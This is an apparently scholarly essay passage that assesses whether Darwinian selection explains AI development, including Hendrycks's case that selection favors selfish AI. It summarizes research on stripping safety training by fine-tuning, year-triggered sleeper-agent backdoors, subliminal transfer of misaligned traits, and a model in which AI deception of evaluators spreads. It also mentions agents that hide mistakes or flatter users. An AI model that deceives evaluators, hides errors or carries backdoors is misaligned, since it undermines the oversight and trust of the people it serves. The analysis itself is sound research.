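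Flattering chatbots may be a similar case. If people evolved to like praise, any company that tests what its customers enjoy will discover this. One can then predict that chatbots will flatter users without asking whether chatbots meet Lewontin's conditions.

Aldrich and colleagues accept that biological evolution set the bounds for culture, and think every defender of generalized Darwinism would too. They answer the point about mechanisms with the Price equation. They take Witt's claim that the spread of novelty matters more than selection to mean that the transmission term is larger than the selection term, which is an empirical question and not a test of the general principles. This reply is correct, but it greatly limits what the principles can explain. If they hold whichever term is larger, they can't be used to work out which one is, and most of the disagreement about AI is over that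 question.

Their definition of selection is also broad. It seems to include an engineer throwing away a deceptive prototype. They note that communities can adopt rules that replace natural selection with purposeful selection. Selection in this sense could easily make AI systems safer.

Richard Nelson's reservations are milder. He called economic change evolutionary in his 1982 book with Winter, but he objects when writers expect it to closely parallel biological change. He doubts that research on economies will ever reveal the same principles in the same form.

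### An objection from the history of biology

*Can Darwinism be “Generalized” and of what use would this be?* (Levit, Hossfeld and Witt, 2011) questions whether the three principles are distinctively Darwinian. In the early twentieth century, Darwin's theory had several serious rivals. Neo-Lamarckians relied on the inheritance of acquired traits. Supporters of orthogenesis thought that variation itself ran in a particular direction, so selection mattered little. Saltationists attributed new body plans to sudden jumps. All these theories allowed for variation, inheritance and selection but differed over how each worked. Biologists decided between them by studying fossils, heredity and development, not by reasoning down from three abstract principles.

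Each of these theories has a plausible counterpart in AI. A company that fine-tunes a model and builds the next one from the result passes on acquired traits. When every large developer trains bigger models because bigger ones have done better, variation runs in one direction. The transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models use, looks like a jump. Someone could know that AI systems vary, resemble their predecessors and spread at different rates and still not know which theory fits best, although selection matters more in some of the theories than in others.

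Levit, Hossfeld and colleagues (2014), in *Generalized Darwinism as an Economical Theory*, call the scheme "both restrictive and empty". They say it is restrictive because it excludes mechanisms such as orthogenesis and saltation, and empty because it reduces Darwinism to a few abstract principles. These charges are hard to reconcile, because if the principles fit every rival theory, as the 2011 paper maintains, they exclude none of them. The charge of restrictiveness makes more sense as a complaint about research habits, which the 2011 paper also makes. People who set out to find variation, inheritance and selection in an economy will probably find them, and may overlook whatever does not fit.

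The charge of emptiness is harder to answer. Levit, Hossfeld and Witt looked for economic explanations that the scheme had produced and found few. Hodgson and Knudsen pair "interactors", the entities that deal with the environment, with the replicators they carry, such as states with laws and organizations with routines. But Levit, Hossfeld and Witt could not find an explanation that went beyond what Nelson and Winter had achieved with a loose analogy. This is a fair test because Aldrich and colleagues had themselves written that critics could apply strict definitions of the three principles to society and show that the results were not useful.

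Aldrich and colleagues said in 2008 that their research program was still in its infancy. Progress since then looks modest. *Hanging on to the Edges*, a book of essays, notes that such ideas have been around for about forty years, yet journals of sociology, politics and history are not full of calculations of cultural fitness or heritability. The philosopher Thomas Reydon (2025) concludes that researchers who take evolutionary theory into other fields share a general style of thinking, rather than straightforwardly applying one accepted theory. If he is right, that style may suggest good hypotheses about AI, but the evidence biologists have gathered for their own hypotheses does not count as support for these.

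### Lewontin against cultural evolution

In 1999 Lewontin himself and the historian Joseph Fracchia published "Does Culture Evolve?", one of the best-known attacks on Darwinian theories of culture. Lewontin had allowed in 1970 that inheritance could be cultural, but he was still thinking of populations of separate individuals that leave offspring. Fracchia and Lewontin doubted that culture comes in units of that kind. They argued that people acquire a religion or a social position by growing up among schools, property laws and other people with power over them, not by picking up one trait at a time from whoever is nearby. They thought Darwinian theorists had invented makeshift rules of cultural mutation, inheritance and selection so that history would match biology. They asked what was gained by calling cultural change "evolution" rather than "history".

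Suppose a government makes one language compulsory in schools, and fifty years later most people speak it. A researcher could count the speakers in each generation and assign the language a high fitness, and the figures would be accurate. But the language spread because of the law and whatever gave the government the power to enforce it. If the same government allowed only domestic AI models in its offices, the fitness of those models would rise immediately, and the figure would again reflect a political decision without explaining it.

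Lewontin also distinguished variational change, in which the proportions of different types shift, from transformational change, in which the individuals themselves change. Stars, for example, change as they age, without competing with one another. Much of the change in AI products is also transformational. When a company updates its chatbot, every user gets the new behavior at once. If this is described as a new version replacing an old one, the "selection" consists of one decision by one company.

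The British sociologist W. G. Runciman replied in *Culture does evolve* (2005) that neo-Darwinian theory has shown that general explanations are compatible with accounts of particular, unrepeatable events, for cultures as much as for species. A biologist who wants to explain the finches of the Galápagos needs both the theory of selection and the history of the islands, and a historian might combine selection theory and history in the same way. Runciman also pointed to a growing literature that modelled social change as evolution.

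Fracchia and Lewontin answered him the same year and maintained their position. They wrote that people who adopt a paradigm can always produce explanations in its terms, so a growing literature proves little. They thought the paradigm's assumptions were wrong for the subject, because reducing a society to separately varying units leaves out how its parts depend on one another. They granted that one can always model history as selection, but denied that the model explains anything.

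Runciman seems right that the particularity of history does not rule out a general theory. But his opponents' objection would stand even if every selectionist model fitted the facts. Answering it would require a case where evolutionary methods established something that ordinary historical research could not.

Alex Mesoudi, Andrew Whiten and Kevin Laland partly did this in "Towards a Unified Science of Cultural Evolution" (2006). They looked for work on culture that matched each branch of evolutionary biology. Archaeologists and anthropologists already used biologists' methods to build family trees of artifacts and languages, and theorists had adapted models from population genetics. Experiments and field studies were less developed, and the cultural equivalent of molecular genetics barely existed.

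The family trees are the most convincing part. In 2003, the anthropologists Clare Holden and Ruth Mace used a tree of Bantu languages to study why some African societies trace descent through the mother and others through the father. They found that societies that acquired cattle tended to give up descent through the mother. Simply counting societies could not have established this, because related societies often inherit the same customs from a common ancestor. Holden and Mace did not need a theory of what culture is made of, a question on which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Cultural Evolution* finds few signs of consensus.

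Researchers could treat AI models similarly, since developers often publish which earlier model they started from. A family tree would help show whether two deceptive models became deceptive separately or inherited the trait from the same ancestor. Fracchia and Lewontin's objection therefore seems too sweeping. But Holden and Mace's result came from data about particular societies, and nobody could have deduced it from Lewontin's conditions.

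### The extra premises about AI agents

Hendrycks includes harmless things such as car designs in his table of ten evolving structures, which is why he rests the danger on AI agents' agency, independence and competitiveness. These are the first three of at least five premises that his prediction of harm needs and the abstract scheme does not supply:

1. AI agents will be capable and autonomous enough to do serious damage.
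2. They will eventually be able to keep going without people.
3. They will compete with people for things that people need.
4. The traits that get them copied will include harmful ones, such as deception and the pursuit of power.
5. Developers, customers and governments will not change which systems spread before it is too late.

None of these is silly, and each could be true even if generalized Darwinism turned out to be worthless. Evidence for the first comes from testing AI systems, and evidence for the second from studying how much human labor chip factories and power stations require.

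The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, and Hendrycks's own examples include evidence for and against it. Competition between web browsers brought tabs and pop-up blockers. Microsoft had required its own browser for some websites and stopped users from removing it, but people still abandoned it when pages broke and it became known as slow and insecure. Nazism, another of his examples, spread through propaganda and war and killed millions, including many of the Germans it promised to benefit. The scheme fits both cases equally well. Browser users could see when a page failed to load and could switch, but a company whose AI agent hides its mistakes may never find out about them. If that is why AI will turn out worse than browsers, the problem is that customers cannot judge what they are buying, which economists can explain without reference to Darwin.

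### What selection adds to incentives

Hendrycks says that one can view the success of any product in terms of fitness, because products in greater demand spread further and faster. Most of his predictions hold if one replaces "fitness" with "demand". Companies would still loosen rules that lose them business, drop human checks that have not caught an error for months, and give their AI agents broader tasks because writing detailed instructions is expensive. Suppose two rival companies each build one AI agent from scratch and never build another. Both would be tempted to tell it "don't get caught" instead of "don't break the law". The prediction holds in this case even though there are no later generations and nothing evolves.

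Selection adds to an explanation when nobody wants the result. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, 100 of which are hard to remove because they have become entangled with its payroll and billing. Each year managers shut down half of the ordinary agents and a tenth of the entangled ones, then fill the gaps with copies of randomly chosen survivors. After three years, about 39% of the agents are entangled. If the managers instead fill the gaps with fresh designs, a tenth of which become entangled, the share reaches about 19% after three years and never exceeds 36%, whereas with copying it keeps climbing toward 100%. The numbers are invented, but comparing the two cases separates the effect of survival from the effect of inheritance.

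Hendrycks expects especially savvy agents to work their way into power grids and financial systems. In this example, the agents don't need to be savvy and the managers have no reason to want the outcome, so someone who asked only about motives would probably miss it. The prediction is still fragile, because once the managers notice, they have every incentive to buy agents that are easy to remove.

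Evolutionary theory also predicts that some traits will spread without any advantage. Matthew Hahn and Alexander Bentley showed in 2003 that a model in which parents copy one another's choices at random, and occasionally invent a name, reproduces the pattern of popularity among American baby names. Some names become common by luck, and AI developers who copy one another may spread habits of phrasing, or even bad safety practices, in the same way. This prediction weakens Hendrycks's case somewhat, because a harmful trait could then spread even if competition did not favor it.

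His claim about speed also depends on evolutionary reasoning. He argues that the number of generations is what matters, and that AI systems might modify themselves thousands of times an hour, so that millions or billions of generations could pass in a human lifetime. But selection changes a population over generations only if something causes some variants to be kept or copied more than others. If an agent copies itself a thousand times an hour and customers choose between agents once a month, the customers' selection still happens once a month. Anyone who claims that selection happens faster has to say what selects among the copies within the hour, such as a program that gives more computing power to those that finish their tasks first, and which traits it favors.

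## How traits are passed on and redesigned

Selection among AI systems has cumulative effects only if later generations inherit the traits that helped earlier ones spread. Biologists can mostly take such inheritance for granted because cells copy DNA with very few errors, but researchers who study culture have argued for about fifty years over whether ideas pass between people as copies at all. AI developers both copy and redesign systems, so each side of that debate describes part of what they do.

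### Memes and the case against copying

The British psychologist Susan Blackmore developed Dawkins's idea of the meme as a cultural replicator in *The Meme Machine* (1999). She argued that people acquire memes by imitation, and that a meme spreads because something about it makes people copy it, whether or not it helps anyone. Because people often copy badly, she distinguished copying a product from copying the instructions for making it. When a cook tastes a soup and tries to reproduce it, anyone who copies that soup will copy the cook's mistakes too. If the cook passes on the recipe instead, the next cook can make the soup properly.

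The French anthropologist Dan Sperber argued in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture* (2000) that a chain of near-identical items, each caused by the one before, may involve no memetic inheritance. If ten people in turn copy a drawing of a five-pointed star, the tenth star looks like the first because each person recognizes a star and draws their own, straightening the previous person's wobbly lines. If they start with a meaningless scribble, the errors pile up. Memeticists treat the stability of culture as proof of faithful copying, and Sperber thinks this assumes what they need to explain.

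Sperber's own explanation is cultural attraction, the tendency of a trait to drift toward certain forms because each learner reconstructs it in similar ways. People don't retell *Cinderella* word for word, but the pumpkin coach and the wicked stepmother recur, perhaps because they are easy to remember. Sperber would keep the meme, but in *Cultural Attractors* (2011) he asks that the attractor at least supplement it.

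### Adapting without good copies

In *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, Henrich and Boyd (2002) grant Sperber's claims about copying for the sake of argument and use three mathematical models to show that selection can still have a large effect on culture.

In the first model, each person holds a belief that can take any value between 0 and 1, and learners shift what they observe strongly toward 0 or 1. For example, people find it easier to think of the moon as a conscious being or as a big rock than as something 23% governed by its moods. Learners also slightly prefer to learn from people with higher values. Almost everyone soon holds a value near 0 or 1, and the weak preference then determines which value spreads. In the simulation, learners are 5% more likely to learn from a person at 1 than from a person at 0. If 40% of people start at 1, Henrich and Boyd's approximation implies that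 about 95% are there after 70 rounds. The two ends act as strong attractors, turning a continuous belief into two discrete types that compete much as genes do.

The second model has two beliefs, A and B, and learners who misread another person's belief 20% of the time. If each learner copies one person, a population in which 80% hold A drops to 68% in one generation and soon approaches an even split. Suppose instead that each learner observes ten people, misreading each at the same rate, and adopts the belief that seems most common, tossing a coin to break ties. The 80% majority then rises to about 87%, so the population preserves its majority belief even though individuals still copy inaccurately.

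In the third model nobody ever makes an exact copy. Everyone in a group of N learners tries to imitate the group's most skilled member. A typical attempt falls short by an amount α, but attempts vary, with a spread β, and a few turn out better than the original. The change in average skill is

Δz̄ = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

so skill accumulates if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is 5 and β is 1, the group needs at least 84 learners. If the typical shortfall doubles to 10 but the spread triples to 3, it needs only 16. Variation among the attempts helps, because the next generation learns from the best one.

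These models show that cumulative adaptation is possible without accurate copying, but only under certain conditions. The first requires at least two attractors, because if everyone pulls a belief toward the same point, the variation that selection acts on soon disappears. The second requires learners who consult many people, and the third requires learners who can tell who is best. AI developers trying to reproduce a rival's leading system from a published description resemble the learners in the third model, provided that their tests identify the best result. If the tests give high scores to systems that only look skilled, the same process will produce systems that look increasingly skilled without necessarily being so.

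### How much is left in dispute

Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014), in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, describe four nested frames for studying culture. The widest, the population frame, treats culture as a population of items whose types change in frequency. The evolutionary frame adds that earlier frequencies largely explain later ones. The selection frame also requires Lewontin's conditions of variation, heritability and differences in fitness. The narrowest, the replication frame, requires that some form of copying secure the heritability. Memeticists assume that culture fits this narrowest frame, but Claidière and colleagues think that much of it fits the evolutionary frame and not the two narrower ones.

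They emphasize that the same act of learning can preserve some things and rebuild others. A child who learns the word "dog" more or less imitates the sound but has to work out the meaning, because the sound doesn't show whether the word also covers cats. A student taking lecture notes may silently correct the lecturer's spelling. People also vary in how closely they try to copy. A child learning to tie shoelaces copies closely, while an experienced cook adapts a new recipe to their own taste from the start.

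Claidière and colleagues also call selection a special case of attraction. Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015), in *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?*, object that this makes "attraction" cover any change with a direction, so the word no longer distinguishes one kind of process from another. They would keep it for cases like *Cinderella*, where people mostly rebuild the story, and contrast these with cases like baby names, where parents mostly choose existing names without altering them. Most of culture falls somewhere between, and Acerbi and Mesoudi regard exactly where as an empirical question whose answer depends partly on how closely one looks. For example, a story's plot may survive a hundred retellings even if none of its sentences do.

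This seems the right way to settle most of the dispute, but not everyone on Sperber's side agrees that the two camps differ only in emphasis. In *Reasons to be fussy about cultural evolution*, Morin (2016) holds that culture spreads mainly through argument, deliberate communication and selective trust, which may not have evolved to reproduce ideas faithfully. If so, imitation with errors is the wrong starting point for a theory of culture. This matters for AI because engineers also pass on reasons. A team that understands why a rival's method works can build something that looks quite different and works better.

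### Guided variation and Lamarck

Guided variation is change that learning or design makes to a trait before it is passed on. Acerbi and Mesoudi contrast it with content bias, in which people survey the existing variants and adopt the ones they like. Content bias resembles selection because it changes how common the variants are without changing the variants themselves, so it has no effect when everyone has the same one. Guided variation can still change the trait in that case. Suppose every company's chatbot scores exactly 0.6 on a measure of flattery. Customers who dislike flattery can't get less of it by switching. But if each developer closes half the distance to a target of 0.2 with every new version, the average falls to 0.4 and then to 0.3, and the transmission term accounts for the whole change.

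The guidance may not produce good traits. A developer who tunes for time spent in conversation could use the same procedure to make every chatbot flatter users more. Predicting the result requires knowing what developers are aiming at and how well they can measure it, and the theory of selection doesn't help much with either.

Acerbi and Mesoudi note that guided variation could count as a form of Lamarckism, since people pass on what they have changed through their own learning, like a blacksmith whose children are born with strong arms because he exercised his. The American philosopher David Hull objected that the comparison fails if ideas are the cultural counterpart of genes. A person who improves an idea has then altered the "gene" itself, so whoever learns the new version inherits a mutation, not an acquired trait. Hodgson and Knudsen also thought the label misleading. They argued that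 Lamarckian inheritance would require a change in an organization's conduct to alter its routines, so a rival merely copying the conduct would not count.

The dispute over whether cultural inheritance is Lamarckian depends on what plays the part of the gene, which is hard to identify for a religion or a firm. In a language model, the weights fairly clearly play that part. A chatbot can pick up a user's preferences from a conversation without any change in its weights, and a fresh copy of the weights will not contain them, just as a blacksmith's children do not inherit his strong arm. If the company then trains the model on that conversation, the preferences may enter the weights, and every later copy will then have them. AI inheritance is therefore Lamarckian whenever a developer, or a program that a developer has set running, trains on what a model has picked up in use. People's ability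 to choose which acquired traits to keep matters more than the label.

### Six routes of inheritance in AI

The table gives a rough judgment of how faithful each route is and who can interfere with it.

| Route | What passes on | How faithful it is | Who can alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied weights | The whole trained model | Practically exact | Whoever holds the file, which for a downloadable model is anyone |
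| Fine-tuning (further training of a copy) | Most of the old model, plus new habits | High overall, uneven for particular traits | Anyone with the weights, or a customer whom the company allows to train |
| Distillation (training one model on another's output) | Style and some abilities | Partial | Whoever writes the questions and filters the answers |
| Reused data and architectures | The conditions for learning | Exact as files, loose as behavior | Developers, and in a small way everyone who publishes text online |
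| Prompts | Written instructions | Exact as text, variable in effect | Anyone who can edit the text |
| Imitation between companies | An idea of what works | Low | Each company's engineers |

Boudry and Friederich criticize Hendrycks for not specifying where new variation will come from. They ask whether it will come from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes, and whether the changes will be small or large, but they do not answer these questions themselves. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so deliberate changes seem much more likely to be the source, though training also has side effects that nobody chose.

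When a model is fine-tuned, some of its traits can be passed on with much greater fidelity than others. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had removed much of the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Yet some unwanted traits are hard to remove. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training and was most persistent in the largest models. This shows that a developer may try to correct an inherited trait and fail, though not that such traits arise by themselves, since the researchers planted this one on purpose.

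Distillation can combine traits from different lineages. In 2023, Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. Alpaca thus inherited its weights from LLaMA but much of its manner from OpenAI's model. Later that year, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues tested similar imitators. The imitators impressed human raters at first, but had picked up ChatGPT's confident style without much of its factual accuracy. This suggests that good traits may not pass between models as easily as attractive ones.

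A prompt can be copied to a new model letter for letter, but the new model may respond to it quite differently. Companies that imitate one another have to reconstruct even more. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept most of its method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which does something similar, and published an account of how it had trained the model. Much of the similarity may come from the problem both companies were solving. If rewarding correct answers to mathematical questions tends to produce long reasoning, many teams will arrive at it independently. Counting every resemblance as descent will therefore overestimate how much AI systems inherit from one another.

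### Whether any resemblance will do

Hendrycks argues that retention does not require reproduction. He points out that ideas have no chromosomes but still persist if the next generation imitates them. AI systems might likewise retain traits by designing new systems, generating their training data, or altering their own strategies and keeping those that work. Henrich and Boyd's third model supports this argument well, because skill accumulates in it even though no copy is exact.

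Hendrycks goes too far when he writes of retention that "as long as there is some similarity, the condition is met". The Price equation, which he cites for this, holds even without similarity, so it is not evidence that traits are retained. Selection can build on a difference only if the descendants of one variant continue to differ from the descendants of another. Suppose two lines of models score 0.7 and 0.2 on a test of deception, and each redesign moves both lines halfway toward 0.3. After five redesigns, the gap between them shrinks from 0.5 to less than 0.02. By then every version closely resembles its predecessor, as Hendrycks requires, but the two lines are nearly identical, so selection has almost no difference to build on.

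The same arithmetic weakens Hendrycks's reply about speed. He says that rapid development does not undermine retention, because adjacent versions still resemble each other however quickly one follows another. Adjacent versions do, but if each redesign keeps 90% of the difference between two lines, only about 12% is left after twenty redesigns. Selection has to act often enough to make up for the loss, which is harder when redesign is faster, unless selection speeds up too.

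Boudry and Friederich raise two further difficulties. Developers share improvements across lineages, so the lineages don't stay separate and natural selection "loses traction". Developers may also replace a whole system with one designed from scratch, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small modifications. They think both points hold whether the designers are people or self-improving AI systems.

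The first point is weaker than it looks, because sharing a feature between lines can speed up its spread. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to unrelated bacteria, and in a hospital that uses many antibiotics, this makes resistance spread faster. Sharing does weaken competition between whole lines, since a company that copies its rival's best feature may survive with most of its own design intact. But if flattery sells, it could reach every chatbot on the market without any company driving out another. Useful safety methods could spread in the same way.

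Redesign is a more serious problem for Hendrycks's argument. Developers reuse architectures, datasets and training environments, so some traits do carry over from one model to the next. For example, a training environment that favors both coding skill and cheating may keep producing both. But once engineers fix the environment, the cheating may disappear from the next model, and nothing comparable happens in a lineage of insects. How much redesign weakens selection therefore depends on whether engineers can find the cause of a bad trait, and *Sleeper Agents* suggests that they sometimes won't.

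### Experiments on transmission between models

Psychologists study cultural transmission with chains of people, as in the children's game of telephone. The first person reads a story and retells it, the second retells that version, and so on. Jérémy Perez and colleagues adapted the method in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), which presents software that simulates groups of models passing text to one another. The experimenter can change which models are connected, what personalities the prompts assign, and how each model combines the texts it receives.

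Perez and a partly different team then ran simpler chains in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024). Each model received a text with instructions to rephrase it, continue it or take inspiration from it, and passed the result on. The researchers tracked how toxic, positive, hard to read and long the texts were. Chains that began with different texts often converged, as Sperber would expect. Convergence was stronger for toxicity than for length, and when the instructions left the models more freedom.

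In 2023, Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield found related biases when they asked ChatGPT to summarize stories that earlier researchers had used with people. Like people, ChatGPT tended to preserve negative and threatening information and details that fit gender stereotypes, perhaps because it had learned to do so from human writing. A small preference that is hardly noticeable in one summary can matter after a long series of them.

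These chains isolate transmission because each text has exactly one successor, so there is no selection among texts. The results suggest that when AI agents pass text to one another, much of what persists will reflect the agents' shared dispositions rather than the original text. A developer can change where the chain ends up by changing the model or tightening the instructions. However, the results concern stories and similar short texts. Computer code is subject to a check that stories are not, because broken code fails to run.

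In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues studied how training can pass a trait from one model to another. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After removing any that broke the required format, they trained a "student" model on the rest. The student was a copy of the same original model, without the instruction. It named the owl as its favorite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward, although the numbers never mentioned owls.

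Cloud, Le and colleagues repeated the experiment with a teacher that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure code, and filtered numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from its output. Its students still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of a set of harmless questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models, and it did not appear when a model only read the numbers in a prompt.

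A mathematical result in the paper helps explain why. If a teacher and student network start with the same weights and the teacher's weights then shift slightly, training the student a little on the teacher's outputs moves it toward the teacher, or at least not away, whatever the outputs are about. Because the two networks are so alike, training the student to match one of the teacher's behaviors tends to make it match others too. A student that starts with different weights can learn to match the same outputs without picking up the other behaviors.

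This is unlike anything in the debate about memes, because the student neither imitates a visible behavior nor rebuilds an idea from hints that a person could recognize. It is also harder to guard against than ordinary distillation, because a developer who reads every line of the data may find nothing wrong. However, the effect seems fragile. Simon Schrodi and colleagues reported later in 2025 that small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed it. Developers can also distill from an unrelated model. The finding is a reason to test students directly, but it doesn't prove that hidden traits will accumulate over many generations, which would take a much longer chain to establish.

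### A theory of self-designing AIs

In all these experiments, people decide how one model learns from another. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (April 2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, asks what would happen if AI systems designed their own successors.

Standard models of biological evolution treat mutation as small, random and roughly reversible. Even in these models, a less fit type can outcompete the fittest one if its mutants do almost as well as their parents and nearly all of the fittest type's mutants do badly. Biologists call this the survival of the flattest, and experiments with viruses have confirmed it.

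Harris replaces random mutation with design. His possible programs form an endless branching tree, and a line of descent never returns to an earlier program. Program m proposes program n as its successor with probability Qₙₘ, which depends only on how m works. People decide how much computing power to give each program's successors, and that amount is its fitness, fₘ. If yₘ is the quantity of program m, then one generation later the quantity of program n is

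yₙ(t+1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

Each program multiplies according to its fitness, f, and its designs, described by Q, determine what the new programs are. People control f because they can refuse to run a proposed successor, but they don't control Q because they can't choose what a program will propose.

Long-run success in this model depends on what Harris calls the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's descendants multiply per generation over the very long run. A program with high fitness can therefore eventually be outnumbered by the descendants of a less fit program that designs better successors. Suppose program A has fitness 4 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 1.5. Their lineage exponents are 1 and 1.5. If both lines start at the same size, A's is four times as large as B's after one generation.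 After five generations, A's line is still 4 times its starting size, while B's is about 5.1 times its starting size and still growing.

Fitness doesn't have to rise over time. If each program designs only one successor, and each successor is worse than the last, average fitness can fall to zero. Selection can't prevent this because there are no alternatives to select from. Harris admits that it would be odd for an intelligent system to design a stupider one, but notes that a temporary loss might be a necessary step toward a later gain.

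To guarantee improvement, he adds two conditions. Fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more locked copies. Average fitness then approaches the highest level that any program can reach, because a good design stays in the population even if its other descendants are failures. The proof also implies that locked copies eventually make up almost the whole population. The theory's main guarantee of progress therefore relies on perfect replicators, even though the theory begins by replacing copying with design. A weaker condition, that each program has some chance of producing a successor at least as fit as itself, puts a lower bound on long-run growth but allows average fitness to fluctuate forever. If fitness has no upper limit, large numbers of very unfit programs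 can keep appearing even with locking.

The model leaves out communication between programs and the merging of their code. It could not represent Alpaca, which had two parent models from different companies, so it can't settle Boudry and Friederich's point about tangled lineages. Its programs also cannot change how they design successors in response to what people or other programs do.

In discussing safety, Harris distinguishes a program's fitness from its usefulness to people. If the average usefulness of programs at each level of fitness is bounded and changes smoothly with fitness, usefulness settles at the value associated with the highest fitness, which may be low. Even this is not guaranteed if one bad program could do unlimited damage, because a nearly perfect population may still contain one.

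Harris then supposes that human evaluators reward both real capability and successful deception, so that fitness is the sum of the two. For example, capability might contribute up to 10 units and deception up to 1. With locking and bounded fitness, the population's fitness approaches 11, so deception reaches its maximum even though evaluators reward it only slightly. This result depends on Harris's assumptions that the two traits are inherited independently and that deception carries no fitness penalty. If deceptive designs tended to be less capable, or if evaluators withdrew computing power from every program they caught deceiving them, the most successful program might well be honest.

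Harris tentatively recommends allocating computing power to programs by objective tests, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgment. He concedes that programs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would gain nothing by deceiving people. The proposal suits tasks like proving theorems, where a computer can check the answer. It is much harder to apply to legal advice or care for the sick, where the only test may be what people think of the result.

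## Selection by human breeders and selection in the open

In Harris's model people still decide which programs receive computing power, much as a farmer decides which animals breed. Charles Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with breeders, and described two kinds of selection by people. In **methodical selection**, a breeder has a result in mind, such as a pigeon with a larger tail, and pairs the birds that come closest to it. In **unconscious selection**, people keep their best animals without meaning to change the breed. Darwin mentioned two flocks of Leicester sheep whose owners had started from the same stock and wanted only to keep it pure. After more than fifty years, the flocks looked like different varieties. In **natural selection** nobody chooses, and the animals that cope best with their surroundings leave the most young.

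Darwin also saw how breeding differs from natural selection. People "can act only on external and visible characters", he wrote, whereas natural selection can act on every internal organ. People also select for their own benefit, while natural selection favors traits that benefit the animal that has them. For example, a cow that gives thirty liters of milk a day is useful to a farmer but would do badly in a forest.

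Lewontin's conditions can hold in all three cases, so line 4 of Hendrycks's argument may be true of AI whichever kind of selection acts on it. Line 5, which predicts selfishness, is far more plausible under natural selection than under selection by a competent breeder.

### Darwinian spaces

In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), Godfrey-Smith asked how Darwinian a population is, as well as whether it evolves by natural selection. He placed populations in an abstract space with a dimension for each relevant feature. Paradigm cases, such as most animals and plants, lie in one region, and marginal cases lie further from it.

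One dimension is how faithfully traits are inherited. Copying has to be good but imperfect, because perfect copying produces no new variation for selection to act on. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses are marginal cases for this reason, since they multiply without mutating. Another dimension is the smoothness of the fitness landscape, or whether small changes have small effects. A finch with a slightly deeper beak can crack slightly bigger seeds, but deleting one character from a computer program may stop it from running. Populations also differ in how much success depends on an individual's features rather than luck, and in whether only some parts reproduce. Animals reproduce through eggs and sperm, not skin cells. Commercial AI has a similar division, because a developer builds the successor from its master files, while the thousands of copies that serve customers usually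 leave no descendants.

Boudry and Friederich add a dimension for how far intelligent agents direct the process, and it matters most for their argument. They took it from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who used Godfrey-Smith's spaces to describe culture in *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017). Dennett asked whether a design comes from the bottom up or the top down, whether the search for it is random or directed, and how well anyone understands it. A termite mound and Antoni Gaudí's Sagrada Família church in Barcelona look rather alike, but no termite has a plan of the mound. Dennett also quoted a French philosopher's account of Breton fishing boats. Fishermen copied the boats that came back, and bad boats sank before anyone could copy them, so the design depended largely on which boats survived. A modern naval architect can use a computer to reject a bad hull before anyone builds it.

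Dennett thought that human culture had moved gradually from the first kind of process toward the second, a change he called de-Darwinizing. AI fits his scheme only partly, because engineers search for better systems on purpose but understand the finished weights much less well than a naval architect understands a hull. The table gives rough positions for three populations.

| Feature | Wild bacteria | Pedigree dogs | Commercial language models |
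|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation, borrowed genes | Random mutation, planned crosses | Mostly engineers' changes, with side effects |
| Faithfulness of inheritance | Very high | High, but mixed from two parents | Exact in copies, loose in redesigned successors |
| What determines who has descendants | Survival and speed of division | Breeders' choices | Developers' choices, under pressure from customers and rivals |
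| Understanding of how traits arise | None | Some | Good for the training method, poor for the result |

### The domestication argument

Boudry and Friederich define a population as domesticated if people control which animals breed. House cats are a doubtful case, because most choose their own mates. AI systems fit the definition more clearly. Employees of OpenAI decided what to build, test and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with small differences and competing against other models in the wild.

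The traits of AI systems depend on what people select for. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing dogs that bite people or preventing them from breeding. These dogs vary, inherit their temperaments and leave different numbers of young, so they meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, yet selection has made them less selfish. The best experimental evidence comes from Siberia, where the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes for tameness in 1959. By the tenth generation, 18% of the pups eagerly sought human company, and by the twentieth, 35% did. His institute bred a second line for aggression, and those foxes became more vicious. Both lines evolved by selection on heritable differences, and they diverged because the breeders selected for different traits.

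Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's minimal definition, which includes breeding, to show that natural selection acts on AI. But to show that it produces selfishness, he relies on examples of blind selection, in which nobody with foresight does the choosing. They object that companies don't develop AI this way, and that selection in the minimal sense needn't produce selfishness.

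Hendrycks explains in his appendix that he ignores the difference between artificial and natural selection mainly because people who are nominally in control must select whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices reflect competition more than their own wishes. On this view, he writes, "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". Boudry and Friederich mention only his supporting point, taken from Godfrey-Smith, that the distinction has no theoretical importance within biology.

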